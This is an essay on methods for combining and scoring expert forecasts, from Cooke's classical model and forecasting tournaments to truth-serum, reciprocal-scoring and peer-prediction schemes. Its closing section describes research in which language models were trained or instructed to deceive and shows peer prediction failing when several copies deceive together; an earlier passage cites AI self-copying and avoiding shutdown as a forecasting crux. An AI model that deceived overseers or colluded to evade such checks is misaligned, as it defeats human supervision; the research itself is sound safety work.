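The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method of combining expert judgments that relies on such questions. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that the true value should have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

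The calibration score compares these proportions with the ones that actually occurred, s. With N seed questions, the organiser calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as D. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this far off through bad luck.

An expert can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The organiser sets a range that holds all the experts' answers and calculates the share of it, rᵢ, that each of the expert's bins covers. In the simplest version, the information score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), which is higher when the expert concentrates the probability in a narrow part of the range. The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by average information, or zero if calibration is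 below a cut-off.

Suppose two ecologists, Ana and Ben, answer 20 seed questions about nests, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the sums short, each ecologist gives equally wide ranges every time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (5, 50 and 95 per cent points) | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True values in each bin (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.006 |
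| Information | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of the total weight, with no cut-off | 98% | 2% |

Ben's ranges are a quarter as wide as Ana's, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside them, when only two should have. These misses lower his calibration score so much that his precision hardly counts.

Weights fitted to the seed questions will naturally do well on those questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke therefore re-examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, calculating the weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, weighted combinations beat equal-weight ones in 26 of the 33, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. They won because they were about twice as informative, although they were somewhat less well calibrated.

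*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, supports the same conclusion. Personality and ability tests help predict who will forecast well when forecasters have little track record, but past accuracy becomes the better predictor as results come in. Weights based on these predictors also work on new data.

Both results show skill carrying over from some checkable questions to others of the same kind. Cooke's studies can seldom test whether it carries over further, because people hire experts when the answers they want are unavailable. How closely the seed questions resemble the target questions is a matter of judgment. Seed questions about last year's bird counts might identify ecologists who know birds well but don't know how a forest changes over decades.

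### What the Good Judgment Project established

The best evidence that procedures can improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won the geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether a ruler would fall or what a commodity would cost, and most questions closed within months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams, so the differences between the groups reflect the procedure rather than who chose it.

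Training in probability and common biases took less than an hour a year and improved forecasters' accuracy by about 10 per cent. Working in a team improved it by about another 10 per cent. Forecasters who could see other people's estimates but not discuss them were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than teams, which suggests that exchanging reasons helped more than seeing the numbers alone. The largest gain came from an algorithm that required no discussion. It gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined forecast further from 50 per cent, and it was 35 per cent more accurate than a simple average.

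Researchers later estimated that about half of the gains from training, teaming and selecting the best forecasters came from less random noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from better information. If that is right, these procedures should help most on questions where people's errors are scattered, and much less where everyone errs in the same direction.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) raises two objections to extending such results. Superforecasters are a small minority of volunteer forecasters, whom researchers select by their results. Tournament questions are also tightly defined and leave out much of the mess of real decisions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that, for threats to humanity, feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

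### Four months of argument about extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to address these problems directly. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October, they debated how likely various threats were to kill at least a tenth of humanity, or all of it. They also forecast many shorter-run events. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the tournament's first results.

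*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. Next the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash. The organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because nobody could score the long-run questions in time.

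Few people changed their minds. The median specialist ended with a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists' estimate fell from 6 to 3 per cent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also moved away from the specialists' initial estimate. Karger warned against reading much into the change, since news during the tournament could also have caused it.

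As with the separate committees at NeurIPS, the disagreement sets a minimum on the error. If the evidence available in 2022 supported one particular probability of extinction from AI, at least one of the two groups was off by a factor of 2.8 or more, the square root of the remaining ratio between their estimates. But the groups agreed on about 0.004 per cent for natural causes such as asteroids, where a long geological record gives everyone the same starting point.

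Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the deadlock puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, with little risk that the results would embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much others shared their long-run fears.

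The discussion may also have been poor. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Everyone went through the same four stages, so there was no independent baseline. The tournament can therefore show that argument failed to settle the dispute, but not whether it made the forecasts better or worse.

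Such a dispute may not affect a decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, without assuming that they are right. Its results change greatly depending on which group's figures it uses. Karger recommends checking for this kind of dependence. If a policy looks sensible at both 0.3 and 3 per cent, the dispute matters less. Otherwise, nobody should be confident about the policy.

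### What the first 38 answers revealed

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Superforecasters were less accurate than specialists on the four questions about progress in AI, giving what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with the specialists' 24.6 per cent. One was whether a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025, and superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. The specialists were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted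 $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

The specialists may have understood AI better, or they may have expected every technology to advance quickly and happened to be right about AI. We can't tell which from the four AI questions, because faster progress in language models alone could account for most of the answers.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts were more credible. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

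This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may appear. The participants differed little in accuracy, and people who disagreed about extinction had made similar short-run forecasts, so the results could hardly have shown which side was more accurate. Even if skill carries over, the correlation could be zero. Skilled forecasters' long-run estimates might cluster tightly around the right figure while the others' scatter evenly on both sides of it, and the two groups would then have the same average.

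The choice of questions may be a bigger problem. Simple rules such as extending the current trend did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. People who expect the world to go on as before do well on such questions. Forecasting extinction requires judging how likely a drastic break from the past is, and a forecaster could have an excellent record on the checkable questions without knowing anything about that.

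Very low probabilities add another source of error. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 per cent gets 0.00001, so no realistic number of such questions would show which forecaster was better. People may also have trouble using very low probabilities. In a survey that Rodriguez and Harris discuss with Karger, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 per cent. After seeing a list of known unlikely events with their probabilities, the same people said one in 30 million. Some had simply picked the lowest number on the list, so the second answer is no more trustworthy than the first. The organisers had not yet tried this on superforecasters or specialists. Election questions would not have exposed this problem, because their answers are mostly between 5 and 95 per cent.

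### The search for questions that would move both sides

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is less likely to explain their disagreement.

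The two groups still hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4, rather than to their opponents' arguments.

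The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Such questions would strengthen the transfer argument, because both sides would have agreed in advance what the short-run answers would imply about the long run. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

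The way probabilities combine explains part of this disappointing figure. In an example from the study, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance that a certain question will resolve "yes" at 20 per cent. A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7. Weighted by their chances, these must average 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because someone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. A question can therefore be unlikely to change a person's mind dramatically even if one of its answers would. In the METR case, a "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, but they thought a "yes" had only about a 1 per cent chance.

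The two groups were closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. They differed mainly about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Events before 2030 can't test most of that difference. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues have since searched more systematically for informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, which participants rated by how informative the answers would be about extinction. Better questions may turn up, but the Institute leaves open how far anyone should trust whichever side proves right about 2030 to be right about 2100.

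### How well did forecasters predict AI?

AI progress lets researchers test transfer without waiting until 2100. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, and their forecasts about AI are now reaching the dates when they can be checked.

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem,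 such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

Forecasters did better in other scorings. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

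Still, the superforecasters' advantage did not fully carry over, even to checkable questions. Their errors on AI were mostly in one direction, whereas the Good Judgment Project's methods had worked largely by reducing random errors. Combining more forecasts does not correct an assumption about the pace of change that the forecasters share.

### Testing transfer by degrees

A critic can always point to some difference between the test questions and the target questions. Defenders of the transfer argument can reply by measuring how quickly a procedure's benefit shrinks as questions become less like the ones it worked on.

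The forest panel's city could ask deliberating panels and independent baselines the same questions three months, one year and three years ahead. Suppose the panels' Brier scores are better than the baselines' by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The city would then have little reason to expect any benefit at 75 years. If the advantage stayed at 0.03 throughout, it would have more reason, though extrapolating from three years to 75 would still be a very long step. The test uses the gap between the two groups because everyone's accuracy tends to fall as the horizon lengthens. Organisers could also vary demonstrability, starting with problems whose answers one member can prove and moving to forecasts that nobody can prove.

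Only parts of such a series exist. Delphi's small benefit on almanac questions also held for forecasts a few months ahead. The answers to the persuasion tournament's questions for 2030 and 2050 will show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight or more. But without a baseline, the answers cannot show whether arguing improved the forecasts.

Researchers have varied the type of question most in studies of AI forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports, from the Forecasting Research Institute's July results, that AI systems are now probably level with skilled human forecasters on ordinary checkable questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) asks how this success fades on harder types. One harder type is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won an election. When the Institute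 tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what the questions meant. Newer models may do better.

A harder type of question is what the election result would cause, which nobody can observe. The Institute is studying such questions by replaying a strategy game, *Freeciv*, much as Lee and colleagues replayed their simulated worlds. Alexander grants that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both. This is another transfer argument and needs the same support as the first.

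Even a complete series of forecasts, running from next spring's nests towards those of 2100, would cover only part of what the forest panel has to decide. The panel must also decide how much the villagers' access should count against the nests, and it could do this badly even if it forecast well at every horizon.

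## Can judges be scored against one another?

When the forest panel weighs the villagers' access against the nests, its organiser has no test questions with known answers. Peer prediction uses only the panellists' own answers. Some methods estimate each judge's accuracy, and others reward people for answering honestly or carefully when nobody will check their answers. Each method replaces the missing correct answer with an assumption about how the judges' answers relate to the truth and to one another.

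### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three ecologists separately judge from several hundred photographs of nests whether birds used each nest last year. Nobody recorded which nests were used. The first and second ecologists agree on 74 per cent of the photographs, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, and each ecologist is equally likely to misjudge used and unused nests, these three figures are enough to calculate how often each ecologist is right.

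Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Rearranging gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a judge's margin over guessing. It is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If the ecologists' margins are A, B and C, then AB = 0.48, AC = 0.32 and BC = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.64, so A is 0.8 and the first ecologist is right 90 per cent of the time. Then B is 0.6 and C is 0.4, so the other two are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time.

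The same agreement rates would arise if the three judges were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The organiser therefore has to assume that the judges generally do better than chance.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that once the organiser has the accuracies, the best way to combine independent yes/no answers is to give each judge a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that judge's accuracy. The ecologists' weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the first ecologist disagrees with the other two, the organiser should follow the two, because their combined weight of 2.24 is more than 2.20. If the third ecologist were right only 60 per cent of the time, the third's weight would fall to 0.41, and the organiser should follow the first ecologist instead.

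The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, which allows for judges who make one kind of mistake more often than another. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

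Anthropologists use a similar approach, cultural consensus theory, to find out what a community believes, for instance about the causes of an illness, and which members know those beliefs best. This works whether or not the beliefs are true, but someone who uses the approach to find the right answer can be misled by a shared error. If all the ecologists had learned from the same mistaken guidebook, the calculation would rate whoever remembered it best as the most accurate.

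### Why judges must answer before they talk

Suppose now that the first ecologist, who is right 90 per cent of the time, works alone. The other two, who are each right 70 per cent of the time, discuss the photographs. The discussion leads them to agree with each other on 90 per cent of the photographs but makes neither more accurate. Each still agrees with the first ecologist on 66 per cent. From these agreement rates, the calculation gives an accuracy of 95 per cent for the two who talked and 68 per cent for the one who worked alone, so it ranks the best judge last.

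With three judges, the organiser would probably not notice that some had conferred, because there are only three agreement rates from which to estimate three accuracies, and some set of accuracies will usually fit. Four judges give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so if two have conferred, the fit may be poor. But if all four have conferred and every pair agrees on 90 per cent of the photographs, the fit is perfect, and the calculation again estimates each judge's accuracy at 95 per cent.

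The organiser must therefore collect individual judgments before any discussion. The method can still test whether discussion helps if each whole panel is treated as a single judge. Suppose three panels deliberate separately on the same long list of yes/no questions, and each pair of panels agrees on 82 per cent of them. Three other groups vote by majority without deliberating, and each pair of those groups agrees on 68 per cent. If the errors of separate groups are independent, the deliberating panels are right 90 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. The test fails if discussion pushes separate panels towards the same mistake.

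Judges can also share errors without meeting. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), language models from three companies marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63.4 per cent of the assignments, against an expected 18.8 per cent if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at the university where their marks matched the human ones least.

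Some of this overlap may come from the human markers. If a lecturer marks an essay too harshly, three accurate models will all seem to have marked it too generously. But at all three universities, the models also marked weak work too generously and strong work too harshly. Anyone who estimated the models' accuracy from their agreement would mistake this shared error for accuracy.

Despite such overlaps, weighting models by their agreement can help a little. Ai and colleagues put the same questions to four models from different families, estimated each model's accuracy from the agreement rates, and weighted its vote by that estimate. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent on a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, and from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent on multiple-choice exam questions. The best single model scored 91.0 per cent on the exam questions,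 but nobody could have been sure which model that was without the correct answers. On exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17 to only 25 per cent.

### Asking people to predict one another

Estimating agreement rates takes many questions, and the city has only one road to decide about. For a single question, the organiser can also ask people how they think others will answer.

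In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which uses these predictions to reward honest answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. In its basic form, someone who gives answer k receives the score

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share that this respondent predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

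Suppose 65 per cent of residents answer yes to a question, but everyone predicted 75 per cent. Those who said yes score ln(0.65 / 0.75), or −0.14, for their answer, and those who said no score ln(0.35 / 0.25), or +0.34. Everyone also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction.

Honesty is the best strategy because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. A resident who favours closing the road will reasonably expect more support for closure than its opponents expect. She therefore thinks that people will, on average, underestimate that support and that "close it" will be surprisingly common, so her best answer is the one she believes. This argument assumes that she expects others to be honest too, and that everyone would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

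The truth serum rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a resident who believes something false can expect to score best by saying it. On the question of access versus wilderness, which may have no correct answer, the method could still discourage panellists from hiding their real views, but it could not show that two days of discussion had improved those views.

### The surprisingly popular answer

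*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to pick an answer rather than to reward people. Its rule is to choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. If 65 per cent say "yes" but people predicted that 75 per cent would, the rule picks "no".

One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The predictions for yes are therefore too high, and no is surprisingly popular.

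A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose that 85 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would say yes if it were not. People know both figures and at first consider the two possibilities equally likely. Each person then uses their own opinion as evidence. Someone who leans towards yes predicts that 76 per cent will say yes, and someone who leans towards no predicts 71 per cent. The average prediction is about 75 per cent in either case. The actual yes vote will be higher than predicted if Philadelphia is the capital, at 85 per cent, and lower if it is not, at 65 per cent. A majority says yes in both cases, so the majority answer alone does not show whether Philadelphia is the capital.

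Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. In the Philadelphia example, the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions can produce the same votes and confidence levels but have different right answers.

They tested the rule on 490 items. Respondents judged statements about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of artworks. Overall, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, which left the rule little to correct.

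A majority vote can miss some of what experts know, as it did with the artworks. When a work was priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted this shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule allowed for this by accepting a high price even when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

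The researchers could look up the answers to all these questions. Later researchers tried the rule on events that had not happened yet. Michael Lee and colleagues used it to predict the 256 games of the 2017–18 American football season. In that exploratory test, it did better than every alternative they tried, including media experts. In 2020, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues reported three preregistered studies on predicting sports and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people who had demonstrated expertise.

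The rule has done worse with language models. Ai and colleagues prove that majority voting does better on average when judges' errors are independent and the answer options are in random order. In their simulation of four judges who were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time on yes/no questions, majority voting was right 85 per cent of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 80 per cent. The rule has little to correct in this setting, because shuffling the options means that no answer starts out more popular than another. Corsi and colleagues also found that a variant of the rule did worse than averaging the models' marks. This was not a direct test of the rule, because the variant used each model's probabilities for its own mark instead of its predictions about other markers.

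For the forest panel, the rule depends on a minority who know something important and also know that most people don't. A few panellists may have such knowledge about whether the road crosses a nesting site, but are unlikely to have it about the number of birds in 2100. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. On either question, after two days of discussion the panellists would know one another's opinions and predict the vote almost perfectly, leaving little difference between the predicted and actual votes for the rule to use.

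The rule is hardest to defend on questions of value. If 35 per cent of residents put access first when people had expected only 25 per cent to do so, the rule would favour them over the other 65 per cent. That makes sense if the minority has discovered a fact, but if there is no fact to discover, the residents have only misjudged their neighbours' views, which is no reason to let the minority win.

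### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues wanted forecasters to work hard on questions whose answers nobody can ever observe, such as how many lives a policy would save. Under their method, reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

The hope is that everyone will aim for the truth because they expect everyone else to. Astral Codex Ten's 2021 blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the forecasters' Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too.

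But accuracy isn't the only such point. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. A forecaster who did the modelling and answered 500 million while the others answered zero would lose the prize.

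Their solution is to include at least one forecaster who always works hard, and to make sure the others know it. If everyone also believes that hard work would lead them all to the same number, the only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random is the one where they all work hard. The second condition is hard to meet. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also used reciprocal scoring, and its specialists and superforecasters still ended far apart on AI.

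Private information is a second difficulty. Suppose a forecaster reads an important article in a language that few others know. If she thinks the other group has missed it, she will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. For a team of twelve, it is 28 per cent. If each member has only a 1 per cent chance, even a team of 50 will miss the article 61 per cent of the time.

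They also suggest ways to discourage laziness and cheating. Organisers can require visible contributions to the team's discussion and pay for well-argued explanations. They can also add more teams and keep team membership anonymous, so that friends in different teams can't coordinate.

It is harder to deal with a forecaster who thinks the others are biased. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model includes forecasters who care about the truth, with strength α, and about the prize for matching others, with strength π. A forecaster's best report is then

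(α × her own best estimate + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If she has no reason to think that the others will differ from her, she reports what she believes. Suppose instead that she expects 60 nests next spring, thinks the others will say 40 on average, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is then (60 + 3 × 40) / 4, or 45. A larger prize would make her work harder, but it would also move her report closer to 40. The proposed remedy is to recruit forecasters whose records show little bias, which works only if they also show little bias on the new question.

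### What the two studies of reciprocal scoring found

In the first study, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by a form of Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by making the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third was a control group, with prizes awarded by lottery.

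| Group | Median error of central forecasts | Median error of full range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| No accuracy reward | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Lower numbers are better. The scale sets the control group's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. The control group's medians are below zero because some people with very large errors pulled its mean up. On central forecasts, the gap between the Brier and reciprocal groups could easily be due to chance. When participants also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. Both groups clearly beat the control group.

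The study shows that people can try as hard to match experts as to match reality. It offers less support for using the method where nobody can check the answers. The questions resolved within weeks, and participants could look up recent figures. The reciprocal group read that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible and that superforecasters were very accurate, while the control group was asked to give opinions as they would in a chat with friends. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the instructions. The superforecasters were also competing for the best Brier scores. If they served as the panel, the reciprocal group was trying to match people who were themselves scored against the truth, which is impossible to arrange when the truth will never be known.

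For the second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the total. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both thought that a three-week stay-at-home order with a mask mandate and free masks would save many lives, and their combined estimate was more than 40,000.

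Nobody can check those effects, but the teams also forecast total deaths under the policies of the time, which can be checked. For 2020 their combined median was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the count had already reached about 317,000 by the end of September. The median forecaster had put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year at only 5 per cent. The two teams agreed closely about the policies, yet their combined forecast of the pandemic's severity was far too low. The ranking could still be right, since a forecaster can underestimate a pandemic and correctly judge which measures work best against it.

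Later research supports parts of the ranking. It also found contact tracing and bans on large gatherings to be among the less effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that most real orders were less strict than the one they had described.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not. The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15 per cent on average. Their reasons match the problems the method's designers had foreseen. Some forecasters thought the other team was biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even when it might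 be inaccurate.

Shared bias is the most serious of these problems because it can penalise the person who is right. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Suppose a forecaster believed the chance was 50 per cent, and the penalty was the squared difference between her forecast and a benchmark. If the benchmark was the superforecasters' forecast, her penalty would be 0.23 for reporting her own belief and zero for copying theirs. With the actual outcome as the benchmark, it would be 0.25 for reporting her belief and 0.95 for copying. On a question that nobody can ever check, she could be scored only against the superforecasters.

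Reciprocal scoring can still be useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for judgments such as how much an explanation adds or how informative a question would be. It gives people a reason to do the work that they would otherwise lack. But agreement between two teams under reciprocal scoring is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that were not paid to agree.

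### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models because people may not be able to check answers from systems that know more than they do. The usual alternative is to have another model judge the answers, but a capable model can mislead a weaker judge.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give models three roles. A "source" and a "target" each answer the same question, and an "expert" estimates how likely the target's answer is, before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

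ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, it scores −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target. The idea is that an informed and honest answer helps predict even the mistakes of others, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

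If all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, as with the truth serum, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version holds when the models' beliefs differ, as long as the models are numerous and varied enough. Both results assume that at most one model deceives while the rest stay honest, so they don't cover models that deceive together.

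In their main experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to train it to be truthful again, with an expert model about a sixtieth of its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

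Peer prediction often detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source than a strong one, which can work out much of the answer alone, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and gets a lower score.

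The method is less reliable when there are more deceivers. In tests with four copies of one model and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. These copies deceived because they were instructed to. Models that share a false belief from their training would be harder to catch, since each model's mistaken answer would help the expert predict the others'.

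The scores are also more informative about a model's overall performance than about any one answer. With the best expert, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was only 0.19. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low when one of the measures has only two possible values, here correct or incorrect, and that a strong direct judge reached only 0.24.

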